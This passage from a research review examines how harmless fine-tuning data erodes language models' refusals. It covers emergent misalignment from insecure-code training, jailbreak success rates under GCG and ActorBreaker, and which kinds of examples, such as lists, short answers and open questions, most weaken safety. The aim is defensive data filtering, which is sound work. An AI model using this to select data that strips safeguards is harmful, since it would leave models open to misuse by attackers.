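So surface features predict little about harmless data. Gradients may do better, but calculating and saving one for every example takes a lot of compute and storage. Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF to make this practical for the large mixtures developers use in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

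Consider a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs. Its gradient for a single example has about 4.2 million numbers. SimpleLoRIF never builds this full gradient. Since each token's gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and its error signal, the method uses fixed random matrices to shrink these two lists to 32 numbers each, multiplies them and adds up the results over all tokens:

$$M = (E\,P_{\mathrm{out}})^{\top}(X\,P_{\mathrm{in}})$$

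Here *X* holds the inputs and *E* the error signals, with one row per token, and *M* is a 32-by-32 table. Random projection preserves inner products on average, so examples with similar gradients should still have similar tables. The method then replaces *M* with the closest table that is the product of just two lists, *u* and *v*. This reduces 1,024 numbers to 64 per layer. The similarity of two examples is

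$$s(z,z') = \sum_{\text{layers}} (u\cdot u')\,(v\cdot v')$$

For instance, let one example have *u* = (1, 2) and *v* = (3, 1), and another *u′* = (2, 0) and *v′* = (1, 1). Their tables are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the products gives 6 + 2 = 8. The short formula gives the same result, (1×2 + 2×0) × (3×1 + 1×1) = 2 × 4 = 8, without building either table. One factor compares the error signals and the other compares the inputs, so the score keeps the information about errors that hidden states lack.

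Using only the last four blocks of layers saves the most time. Gradients are computed backwards from the output, so the calculation can stop early. In a test of predicting which maths questions a model would newly get right after training, four blocks worked nearly as well as six or eight and cut running time by 91.5% compared with using the whole network. Nobody has shown that the last four blocks are also the best choice for safety.

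Reddy and colleagues also dropped a correction for curvature, which accounts for how gradients change as the weights move. They argue that it is unnecessary because they only need to rank examples. But the correction can change the ranking, so the case for the simpler score depends on how well it works in practice.

### Telling insecure code from secure code

The team first tried the method on emergent misalignment. They used two models already fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral-Small-24B. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the answers that a Claude model judged clearly misaligned. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were, on average, to those of the misaligned answers.

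The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Suppose two insecure examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two secure ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The insecure example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

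| Model | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |

In the fine-tuned Mistral model, insecure examples usually score higher than secure ones, even though they share no subject with the misaligned answers. The separation is weak in Qwen, where an AUC of 0.604 means that the secure example scores higher in about 40% of pairs.

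The scores from before training matter more for screening data. They barely separated the two kinds of code, and in Mistral the insecure examples scored slightly lower than the secure ones. The method therefore could not have warned a developer that this dataset was dangerous, and could at most help to trace the problem afterwards.

Even the result after training has an alternative explanation. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but, as far as the description shows, not on the secure ones. A model's gradients may differ between learned and unfamiliar examples for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Testing on insecure examples held out of training, or repeating the comparison in a model trained on the secure set, would help settle this.

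The signal also depends on which model computes the gradients. The fine-tuned Mistral model still reached an AUC of 0.832 when the misaligned answers came from Qwen. When Qwen computed the gradients and Mistral supplied the answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the secure example scored higher about three times out of four. Because the ranking can reverse, it is not yet reliable for auditing an unfamiliar model.

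### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public post-training mixture of 939,343 examples covering conversation, maths, code, science and safety. They used 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies, as a reference. They grouped these answers into clusters, compared every Tulu example with the average of each cluster, and removed the 20% of examples that were most similar. They called the rest SafeTulu. They computed all the gradients with a small Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

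The team trained four larger models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives, three times each. For one alternative, a language model removed the 20% of examples that looked least safe, and for another, the team removed 20% at random. They also tried the two-sided gradient score of He and colleagues. The table shows the ASR on JailbreakBench requests under GCG, as judged by a HarmBench classifier.

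| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Language-model judge | Two-sided score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The study's main claim is that SafeTulu reduces the ASR by "up to 22%", which is a relative reduction. In Qwen, the ASR fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, or 22%. The reductions in the small Llama and Olmo models were 7.7 points (20%) and 7.0 points (14%). The 8-billion-parameter Llama had the largest relative reduction, 40%, but the smallest in points, 4.7. Removing examples at random also lowered this model's ASR by 2 points, so part of its reduction came from having less data or a different mix.

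SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR in all four models, and most of the gaps are large compared with the standard errors, which are at most 2.6 points. Under ActorBreaker, a jailbreak that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, the gains were smaller, with ASR falling by 3.0 to 6.7 points. The largest of these drops, in Qwen, is uncertain because the results for the full mixture varied widely between runs.

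Capability changed little. In the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, accuracy on GSM8K was 67.5% after SafeTulu and 68.5% after the full mixture, and accuracy on a set of programming problems was 55.2% and 55.3%. On ORBench, which tests models with harmless requests that sound suspicious, refusals fell slightly in three models and rose by less than 2 points in Olmo, so the models weren't simply refusing more of everything. But refusal rates were between 49% and 71% throughout, so all these models were already very cautious with such requests.

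These results show that the choice of examples in a large mixture affects how well the resulting model resists jailbreaks, and that reading the examples for unsafe content is a poor way to choose them. They do not measure safety erosion directly, because Tulu 3 includes its own safety training and the study compares finished models with one another rather than with their state before training. The study also reports no ASR for plain harmful requests.

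Removing more data did not always help. In the small Llama model, the ASR fell from 38.0% to 35.0% with 5% of the mixture removed, to 33.7% with 10% and to 30.3% with 20%, but it rose to 39.0% with 40% removed. Filtering with the language-model judge became counterproductive sooner, between 10% and 20%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that each filter eventually runs out of damaging examples and starts to remove useful ones.

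### What the filter removed

The researchers compared removed and retained examples within each part of Tulu 3 and found three patterns they consider worth investigating. The first is failed tool use. In NuminaMath, where a model solves maths problems partly by running code, the filter more often removed solutions in which the code crashed and the model had to try again. The second is narrative arithmetic, in which a solution carries quantities through a series of everyday steps without using algebra. The third is direct coding tasks, such as a request to write a short Python function.

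The table shows how often the filter removed examples with certain features, relative to the removal rate for the same part of the mixture. The last column multiplies the two rates. It is approximate because the study defines the ratio in two slightly different ways.

| Part of Tulu 3 | Removed overall | Feature | Relative rate | Removed with this feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 7.9% | Code that crashed | 1.71 | about 14% |
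| PersonaHub | 9.2% | Request for a Python function | 1.74 | about 16% |
| PersonaHub | 9.2% | Calculus or differential equations | 0.51 | about 5% |
| CodeAlpaca | 17.3% | Discussion of software architecture | 1.75 | about 30% |
| CodeAlpaca | 17.3% | Runnable code in the answer | 0.89 | about 15% |
| PersonaMath | 17.2% | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 | about 12% |

The filter removed 20% of Tulu 3 overall, but removed crashed code and requests for Python functions at lower rates. These examples stand out only against the rest of their own collections, most of which the filter kept. The evidence on code also conflicts, because in CodeAlpaca the filter tended to keep answers with runnable code and remove general discussion.

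Reddy and colleagues propose that direct, immediately helpful answers may reinforce a habit of complying. This explanation fits the earlier results on lists and short calculations, but the architecture discussions are an exception. Length alone does not explain the effect, because removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 largest parts of the mixture.

The filter removed the largest shares from two collections of safety training data, 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, including some plain refusals. This is likely a side effect of comparing examples only with harmful answers, without safe anchors to cancel out what refusals and harmful answers have in common. Losing too many refusals may also explain why the ASR rose again when the filter removed 40% of the mixture. Some of SafeTulu's benefit could come from a change in the safety data, such as a higher share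 of refusals that include an explanation, rather than from the removal of harmless-looking code and maths.

The comparison with random removal is good evidence that the removed fifth, as a whole, made these models easier to jailbreak than a typical fifth would have. It cannot show which of the roughly 188,000 removed examples were responsible, and Reddy and colleagues call the patterns "suggestive rather than established". They propose using their released data to test this directly by removing only the NuminaMath examples in which code crashed, training a model on the rest, and seeing whether the ASR falls. A fair test would also train a second model with the same number of other NuminaMath examples removed at random, and compare the two models.

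## Outliers, short answers and similarity to the safety-training data

Guan and colleagues tested a score for finding damaging harmless examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat that doesn't use harmful answers as a reference. It did about as well as gradient matching and representation matching, which both need that reference. If closeness to harmful data is what makes a harmless example damaging, the score should have done worse.

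### An example's influence on itself

Gradient matching takes the inner product of two examples' gradients. For an example *z* paired with itself, the inner product is

$$\text{self-influence}(z)=\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta),\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rangle=\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rVert^2$$

which is the squared length of the gradient. An example with the gradient (4, 3) has a self-influence of 25, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers its own loss by about 0.25. Earlier researchers used this measure to find mislabelled training data, because a model has to change a great deal to fit a wrong label.

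Guan and colleagues reasoned that an aligned model's usual answers lie within a safe range and that harmful answers are outliers, so harmless examples that are also outliers might push the weights out of the safe range. This argument's weak point is that self-influence measures the size of an example's gradient and ignores its direction. A refusal that the model was unlikely to produce would also have a large gradient, but training on it should make the model safer. The team had removed refusals from Alpaca and Dolly beforehand, so almost all the remaining examples trained the model to answer. In an unfiltered dataset, a high score could identify examples that make the model safer.

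### Very short answers

More than 90% of the examples with the highest self-influence had extremely short answers. To test whether length itself mattered, the researchers drew 100 random examples from each of several length ranges and fine-tuned Llama 2 on each set. Fine-tuning on answers of fewer than four tokens led to a very high harmfulness score and far fewer refusals. This test used only the 30 requests in HEx-PHI's illegal activity category. The result fits the first-tokens account, since answers this short consist almost entirely of their first tokens.

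The resulting models were also close to useless. The aligned model scored 5.40 on MT-Bench, while the models trained on the first picks from Dolly and Alpaca scored 1.58 and 1.60. When the researchers asked a model trained on one-token answers to recommend an addictive medicine, it named a drug and stopped. A judge may well count that answer as harmful, though it gives the user very little help.

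In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why short answers have such large gradients. In Dolly, answers of 4 to 9 tokens had losses between 2 and 12, while longer answers mostly had losses between 1 and 4. The loss was high at the first token and at the end marker, because the model predicted that a short answer would continue. If each of these two positions has a loss of 6 and every other token has 0.5, the average loss is 4.2 for an answer of three tokens, counting the end marker, and 0.7 for one of fifty. Only the loss at the first token has an obvious connection with refusals. The loss at the end marker trains the model to stop early, which would explain the poor MT-Bench scores.

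Short answers do not always erode safety. Wang and colleagues sorted Dolly by answer length and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000 examples. The group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, produced the lowest ASR, 1.82% on a set of harmful questions called CategoricalHarmfulQA, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The multiple-choice data that Eiras and colleagues tested also has very short answers, and it left the ASR of Llama 2 on AdvBench at 0%. The conflict with the earlier result could come from the model, the use of LoRA or the number of examples. It could also come from the judge, if Llama Guard often passes replies of one or two words that GPT-4 would rate as harmful.

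### Correcting for length

To stop short answers from dominating the ranking, Guan and colleagues added a term for the number of tokens in the answer:

$$\mathrm{score}(z)=\log(\text{self-influence}(z)+1)+\log(\text{length}(z)+1)$$

A 4-token answer with a self-influence of 100,000 scores 11.5 + 1.6 = 13.1, and a 150-token answer with a self-influence of 10,000 scores 9.2 + 5.0 = 14.2, so the longer answer now ranks higher. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, this ranking is the same as ranking by self-influence times length, apart from the effect of adding 1 to each before taking logarithms. Multiplying by length roughly undoes the shrinkage from averaging over an answer's tokens.

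The table shows results after fine-tuning on 100 examples for five passes. GPT-4 scored the answers to HEx-PHI on the usual 1-to-5 scale, and the brackets show the standard deviation over three runs.

| 100 examples | Harmfulness, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca | Harmfulness, Dolly | MT-Bench, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.13 (0.08) | 3.61 | 1.21 (0.11) | 2.91 |
| Two-sided anchoring | 3.52 (0.08) | 4.06 | 3.40 (0.26) | 4.01 |
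| Self-influence, corrected | 3.47 (0.26) | 3.85 | 3.71 (0.10) | 3.48 |

On Alpaca, the two selection methods performed equally. On Dolly, corrected self-influence was ahead by 0.31, about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A general loss of ability cannot explain the safety erosion, because the models trained on random examples had the lowest MT-Bench scores but hardly any erosion. The pattern was similar on Qwen2-7B, where harmfulness scores were 3.22 for corrected self-influence, about 3.05 for two-sided anchoring and 1.63 for random examples.

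These results don't refute the closeness account, though, because the study does not report how closely the selected examples' gradients align with harmful ones. The outliers might also be close to harmful data, in which case self-influence would be selecting for closeness indirectly. The damage also depended on a small selection. On Dolly, the harmfulness score peaked at 50 to 100 selected examples and fell as the researchers added lower-ranked ones.

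### Clusters of similar examples

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* starts from the opposite idea, that damage comes from examples that resemble one another. The researchers used k-means to group Alpaca examples into 20 clusters with similar hidden states in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They chose a cluster of requests for lists and fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from it. Fine-tuning on these did 15.7% more damage than fine-tuning on the 100 examples closest to harmful anchors. A cluster from Dolly did 16.3% more damage than the Dolly examples selected using anchors.

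The study's text does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. For example, if the anchored examples gave an ASR of 60%, a 15.7% gap would put the cluster's ASR at either 75.7% or 69.4%. Either way, the cluster was at least as damaging as the anchored set.

It is less clear that similarity was the cause. The team picked the Alpaca cluster because it contained lists, which earlier work had already found to be damaging. The published examples from the Dolly cluster, such as naming the four oceans or sorting performers into singers and DJs, are also essentially lists. Testing a cluster of equally similar examples in another form, such as one-sentence definitions, would show whether similarity alone is enough. The researchers also tested another explanation, that Llama 2 had seen these examples during its original training, and found little sign of it.

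### Overlap with the safety-training data

In the same study, the researchers also argue that refusals are easier to erode when the fine-tuning data resembles the safety data that taught the model to refuse. Companies seldom publish their safety data, so the team had to train its own aligned models.

They began with base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary conversations. For safety data, they used 7,774 harmful prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses. For each fine-tuning dataset, they ranked these safety examples by how closely their final hidden states resembled those of the fine-tuning examples in a model without safety training. They then built one aligned model with the 5,000 most similar safety examples and another with the 5,000 least similar, and fine-tuned both on that dataset. A moderation model judged the answers to HEx-PHI. Each cell gives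 the ASR with the most similar safety data, then with the least similar.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0% / 6.7% | 44.7% / 39.7% | 39.0% / 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.7% / 10.3% | 52.8% / 48.7% | 80.3% / 70.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.3% / 23.3% | 76.0% / 68.0% | 81.7% / 76.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.7% / 10.3% | 65.7% / 62.3% | 64.7% / 58.3% |

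After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was higher when the safety data was similar to the fine-tuning data in all eight comparisons, and in eight more that used only 1,000 safety examples. The headline reduction of "up to 10.33%" is the percentage-point gap for the larger Llama 2 model on SAMSum.

But much of the gap was there before fine-tuning. The ASR of the larger Llama model with similar safety data started at 16.7% and rose by 63.7 points, while its counterpart's started at 10.3% and rose by 59.7, a difference in erosion of about 4 points. Similar safety data went with a larger rise in only 10 of the 16 comparisons. This check is approximate, because the published starting rates are averages over models prepared for four different fine-tuning sets, but it suggests that the least similar examples may simply have been better safety data.

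The clearest cases are the small Llama model, where both versions started almost level, and Gemma 2 2B with 1,000 safety examples, where the rates rose from 41.7% and 39.7% to 88.3% and 68.3% after SAMSum. On Alpaca, a randomly chosen safety set did worse than the most similar set in five of eight comparisons, although it should fall between the most and least similar sets. The amount of safety data mattered at least as much. With all 7,774 examples, the small Llama model's rate after Alpaca was only 32.3%, lower than with either selection.

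This claim does not contradict two-sided anchoring, in which closeness to safe answers makes an example less dangerous, because the two measure different kinds of similarity. The safe anchors capture what distinguishes a refusal from compliance. A model that has never learned to refuse probably represents the same texts more by subject and form. If the fine-tuning data is similar to the safety-training data in subject and form, a model could first learn to refuse a certain kind of request and then learn from fine-tuning to answer requests that look much like it.

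### Filtering at one sensitive layer

LARF, the hidden-state method of Li and colleagues, scores examples against both safe and harmful anchors at the layer with the most effect on refusals. The anchors come from five harmful requests in each of 20 categories, with each request paired with both a refusal and a compliant answer. When the researchers repeated the selection on Llama 3 using each layer from the 11th on, the examples chosen at the 13th, the layer they had identified beforehand, did the most damage to safety on all three tests.

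LARF was especially good at separating the more damaging examples in Dolly from the less damaging ones. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples gave an ASR of 84.0% on DirectHarm4, compared with 54.0% for random examples and 3.75% for the lowest-scoring. Across three models, two datasets and three tests, LARF's top selection damaged safety more than any other selection compared in 15 of 18 cases. It tied with two-sided gradient matching in one case and did less damage in two than the selection made by GradSafe, which compares gradients using the request alone.

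The examples LARF selects are very different from those ranked highest by self-influence. For Llama 3.1, 872 of the top 1,000 Alpaca examples had point-by-point answers, about three times the dataset's average share, and the answers averaged 349 tokens against 138 overall. The lowest-scoring 1,000 included only five point-by-point answers, and their average length was 48 tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that long, itemised answers disturb a model's habit of refusing briefly. The score may also partly reflect length, because compliant answers to harmful requests tend to be longer than refusals. Length alone would not explain why the score predicts erosion, since the ASR followed no consistent order when Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly by answer length.

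Training on the Alpaca examples that LARF ranked highest raised the attack success rate most for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, and hardly at all for physical harm. Requests on the first four topics are largely writing tasks, which supports the idea that safety erosion spreads most easily to harmful requests that resemble the training data.

A score that can find the 1,000 most damaging examples in a general dataset may be of limited use for cleaning a specialist one. The researchers took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and maths, removed the 2,000 that LARF scored highest, and fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4, now judged by GPT-4o, for the random baseline and then for the filtered data.

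| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28.0% → 22.0% | 14.5% → 10.3% | 37.5% → 31.5% |
| Medical questions | 29.3% → 28.8% | 11.0% → 10.3% | 25.8% → 20.5% |
| Maths | 18.8% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 14.5% | 26.3% → 25.5% |

Filtering helped consistently only with code, where about a quarter of the answers were point-by-point. Such answers made up less than 1% of the medical and maths data, so this filter may have had little to remove.

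### Drift in the weights

Wang and colleagues tracked the model weights throughout fine-tuning. They first trained a copy of each aligned model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted the original weights to get what they call a danger direction. A second copy, trained with preference optimisation on safer and less safe answers, gave a safety direction. As a check, they added multiples of these directions to the original weights. The danger direction made all three models less safe. The safety direction worked as expected in two of them, but not consistently in Llama 2, which was already very safe.

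During fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. In Qwen3-8B, the safety rating given by a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4 over the first 6 units of movement along the danger direction. The movement then slowed, but the rating dropped below 1. The researchers conclude that a model can drift somewhat with little effect before its safety declines quickly.

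The drift may be less specific to danger than its name implies. Supervised fine-tuning on complete answers produced both the danger direction and the drift from harmless data, while the safety direction came from another kind of training. Some of the shared movement could therefore come from supervised fine-tuning in general. Comparing the drift with a direction built by supervised training on safe answers would show how much.

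From this the team derived a score for single examples. If one step on example *z* would change weight matrix *m* by Δ*W*ₘ(*z*), the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(z)=\sum_m\Big[\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z),V_{\mathrm{danger},m}\big)-\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z),V_{\mathrm{safety},m}\big)\Big]$$

This method is close to two-sided gradient matching but uses whole training runs in place of a few anchors, so its results are evidence for a version of the closeness account. In one test, with Qwen3-8B and Dolly, fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples gave an ASR of 71.3%, compared with 68.4% using the danger direction alone and 27.1% using the safety direction alone. Including gradient length made the prediction worse for this model. When the researchers kept the length of each update instead of using cosines, short answers dominated the top of the ranking and the ASR fell to 13.1%.

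### Do the scores pick the same examples?

None of these studies reports how many examples two methods have in common. The best indirect evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who used each score to form five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest to lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group with LoRA. The table shows the ASR on CategoricalHarmfulQA, judged by Llama Guard 3, for the highest group and then the lowest. The reward model in the second row rates how safe the text of each training example looks.

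| Score | Qwen3, Dolly | Qwen3, Alpaca | Llama 3.1, Dolly | Llama 3.1, Alpaca | Llama 2, Dolly | Llama 2, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift score (BeaverTails) | 71% / 3% | 51% / 3% | 80% / 5% | 66% / 0% | 45% / 0% | 30% / 0% |
| Reward model | 60% / 5% | 51% / 7% | 68% / 20% | 70% / 16% | 44% / 0% | 19% / 0% |
| LARF | 84% / 1% | 14% / 2% | 61% / 11% | 65% / 5% | 1% / 2% | 1% / 2% |
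| Self-influence, corrected | 48% / 21% | 3% / 26% | 23% / 28% | 77% / 39% | 3% / 2% | 4% / 5% |
| Two-sided gradient matching | 3% / 16% | 2% / 6% | 57% / 17% | 33% / 27% | 22% / 12% | 5% / 6% |

The scores rank the examples differently. On Alpaca with Qwen3, the group that self-influence ranked first was among the least damaging, while the drift score's first group gave an ASR of 51%. With Llama 3.1 on the same dataset, self-influence found the most damaging group. LARF has the largest gap in the table, for Qwen3 on Dolly, but no useful gap for Llama 2. Even a single method picks different examples for closely related models. LARF's top 1,000 from Alpaca included 872 point-by-point answers for Llama 3.1 but 516 for Llama 3, so at least 356 of the examples differ.

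On Llama 2, fine-tuning on examples selected by self-influence produced an ASR of only 3% to 4%, although Guan and colleagues had used the same score on that model to find examples about as damaging as openly harmful ones. They trained all the weights on the top 100 examples, whereas the comparison used 1,000 and trained LoRA matrices. If self-influence finds a few extreme cases but ranks the rest poorly, the milder examples in the larger set could have diluted the effect of the most damaging ones.

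The drift score did best overall. Two versions of it, with different unsafe data, ranked the five groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings, and the average gap between the top and bottom groups was 49.9 points. Wang and colleagues computed the score at partly fine-tuned weights that they chose for sensitivity, though in 3 of the 12 settings they rejected the most sensitive choice because it didn't predict erosion consistently. This gave the drift score an advantage, since the competing scores had no comparable adjustment. Rankings made with Qwen3-8B carried over to larger models in the family. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 28.9% for the top Dolly group and 2.0% for the bottom group.

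The reward model came surprisingly close to the drift score, with an average gap of 43.8 points, using only the examples themselves. This seems to conflict with the SafeTulu experiment, in which removing the examples that a language model rated least safe had little effect. One explanation may be that Alpaca and Dolly still contained refusals and sensitive requests, since the study reports no filtering. A safety rating would place these at opposite ends of the ranking. Repeating the comparison on filtered data would show whether a reward model can also rank plainly harmless examples.

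### Outliers that resemble one another

A damaging example can be both an outlier and part of a cluster, because self-influence identifies examples that are unusual for the model, regardless of the rest of the dataset. For example, a thousand answers that begin with "1." resemble one another closely, but each may still be unusual for a model that usually opens with a pleasantry.

A short calculation shows how the two properties combine. Training averages the gradients in a batch. If each of *n* gradients has length *r* and the average cosine between pairs is *c*, the average gradient *ḡ* satisfies

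$$\lVert\bar g\rVert^2=r^2\left(\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,c\right)$$

In a batch of 20 with *r* = 1, the average gradient has length 0.22 if the gradients are unrelated (*c* = 0), because they mostly cancel, and 0.72 if *c* = 0.5. Self-influence measures *r*, and clustering is an attempt to raise *c*, although similar hidden states do not guarantee similar gradients. The anchors and the danger direction estimate which way the average points, which self-influence and clustering do not. This direction matters because an update can be large and consistent without affecting refusals.

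This would explain why each predictor works in some settings and fails in others, but no study has measured all three quantities on the same sets of examples. Gradient length is probably the least important of them. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so when every example in a set has a long gradient, most of the extra length cancels. Long gradients were associated with erosion in the 100-example experiments on Llama 2, but this is more likely because they tend to come from answers whose opening words the model assigned low probability.

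## Benign answers that train a model out of refusing

A fine-tuned model that answers a harmful request may have stopped recognising the harm, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. Three studies published between June and October 2026 support the second explanation. In their account, harmless data erodes safety by making a model more compliant, so how dangerous an example is depends on how far it pushes the model towards answering. The earlier methods of gradient and representation matching ranked examples by their resemblance to harmful data.

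### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. When a model answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but its hidden state at the end of the template resembled those for harmless requests it answered. This pattern held in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and suggests that a signal for harm forms first and a signal for refusal forms a few tokens later. Removing the template's closing tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, as judged by keywords.

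The team then changed each signal separately, using harmless requests with an added question about whether the request could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they pushed its hidden states in the direction associated with harmfulness, but still answered no when they pushed them in the direction associated with refusal. A model can therefore move towards refusing without treating the request as more harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. That experiment used openly harmful data, so it did not show whether harmless data has the same effect.

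### The compliance direction

*DataShield* extends this analysis to benign fine-tuning. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal, and recorded the hidden states that Llama 3 computed for each answer. The compliance direction at a given layer is the difference between the two averages:

$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x_i,y_i^{\text{accept}})-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x_i,y_i^{\text{refuse}})$$

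Here *h* is the hidden state averaged over the tokens of the answer. The team also computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmless and harmful requests at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, which is consistent with separate signals.

The researchers then gave Llama 3 the DirectHarm4 requests before and after benign fine-tuning. From the middle layers onwards, the fine-tuned model's hidden states lay considerably further along the compliance direction, but had moved only slightly towards the harmless end of the harmfulness direction. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, harmful and harmless requests still formed separate groups.

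If fine-tuning moved every harmful request the same distance towards the harmless ones, the model would represent each one as less harmful, but the two groups would remain separate. Their separation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and *DataShield* acknowledges that the projections alone cannot rule out such a shift. Still, the finding agrees with the earlier result that the harmfulness signal survived fine-tuning on harmful data.

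The compliance direction may also change during training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the closely related refusal direction in three models during instruction fine-tuning and found that it drifted in all of them, especially early in training. The drift was consistently strong in the layers near the output. A direction measured in the aligned model may therefore describe the fine-tuned model less accurately.

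### Scoring an example by its shift

To score a harmless training example, *DataShield* compares its target answer *y′* with the answer *y* that the aligned model would have given:

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\big(h(y')-h(y)\big)\cdot\hat v$$

where *v̂* is the compliance direction rescaled to length 1. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and that *v̂* = (0.8, 0.6). If the model's own answer has the state (1, 0) and the target answer has (2, 1), their projections are 0.8 and 2.2, and the example scores 1.4. A target answer at (0.5, 0.5) has a projection of 0.7 and scores −0.1. Training on the first example should make the model more compliant, and training on the second should have almost no effect.

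Generating the model's own answer to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt instead. They checked this shortcut on seven datasets with accepting and refusing answers, and found a correlation above 0.9 between the average score and GPT-4's rating of compliance. This confirms that the score separates acceptances from refusals, but not that it correctly ranks harmless answers, all of which comply.

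The researchers used the layer where accepted and refused answers differed most relative to the variation within each group. This was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5. Each is one layer later than the layer identified by a different method in LARF, but this may only reflect how the two teams count layers.

They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, judged by Llama Guard 3, with the two-sided gradient score and LARF for comparison.

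| Model and data | Before | Random | Gradient, top | LARF, top | Compliance, top | Compliance, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 36.75% | 51.25% | 50.50% | 63.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 37.00% | 79.25% | 81.50% | 91.00% | 2.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 26.25% | 28.50% | 38.25% | 47.00% | 0.75% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 21.50% | 75.75% | 82.75% | 84.75% | 3.25% |
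| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 26.25% | 37.25% | 45.25% | 45.50% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 26.75% | 72.50% | 76.00% | 83.50% | 10.20% |

With HarmBench and HEx-PHI included, the set selected by compliance score was the most damaging in 16 of 18 comparisons. Some of its leads over LARF are too small to mean much without repeated runs. The random Dolly sets also seem to have done unusually little damage. Li and colleagues obtained ASRs of 50% to 55% from random Dolly sets of the same size, with the same models, test and judge, so the true advantage over random selection may be smaller than it appears in the table.

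In five of the six rows, training on the lowest-scoring examples left the model safer than before. Refusals left in the training data could again be the reason, as the study does not mention removing them.

Even so, lower-scoring examples also weakened safety. The researchers took 10,000 random examples from each dataset, removed the fifth with the highest scores and trained on the rest. In Llama 3.1, this reduced the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 61.75% to 32.5% for Alpaca and from 80.5% to 47.0% for Dolly, still far above the 11.0% before fine-tuning. Two rows of the Dolly results are identical for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, probably because of a copying error, so the Llama 3.1 results are safer to cite.

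### Open questions and long answers

Dolly labels each example by type of task, so the labels show which tasks score highest and lowest. Brainstorming and open questions were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest-scoring examples in all three models. Classification, questions about a supplied passage, and fact extraction dominated the lowest-scoring ones. The high-scoring answers were also much longer.

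*DataShield* concludes that fine-tuning on open-ended questions makes a model more compliant than fine-tuning on questions with a fixed answer. The low ASRs that Eiras and colleagues found after fine-tuning on multiple-choice tasks support this. But *DataShield* did not train a model on randomly drawn open questions, so its evidence concerns the highest-scoring examples, which may not be typical of their type. As with LARF, the score may partly reflect length. The finding also fits poorly with the damage that very short answers did to Llama 2.

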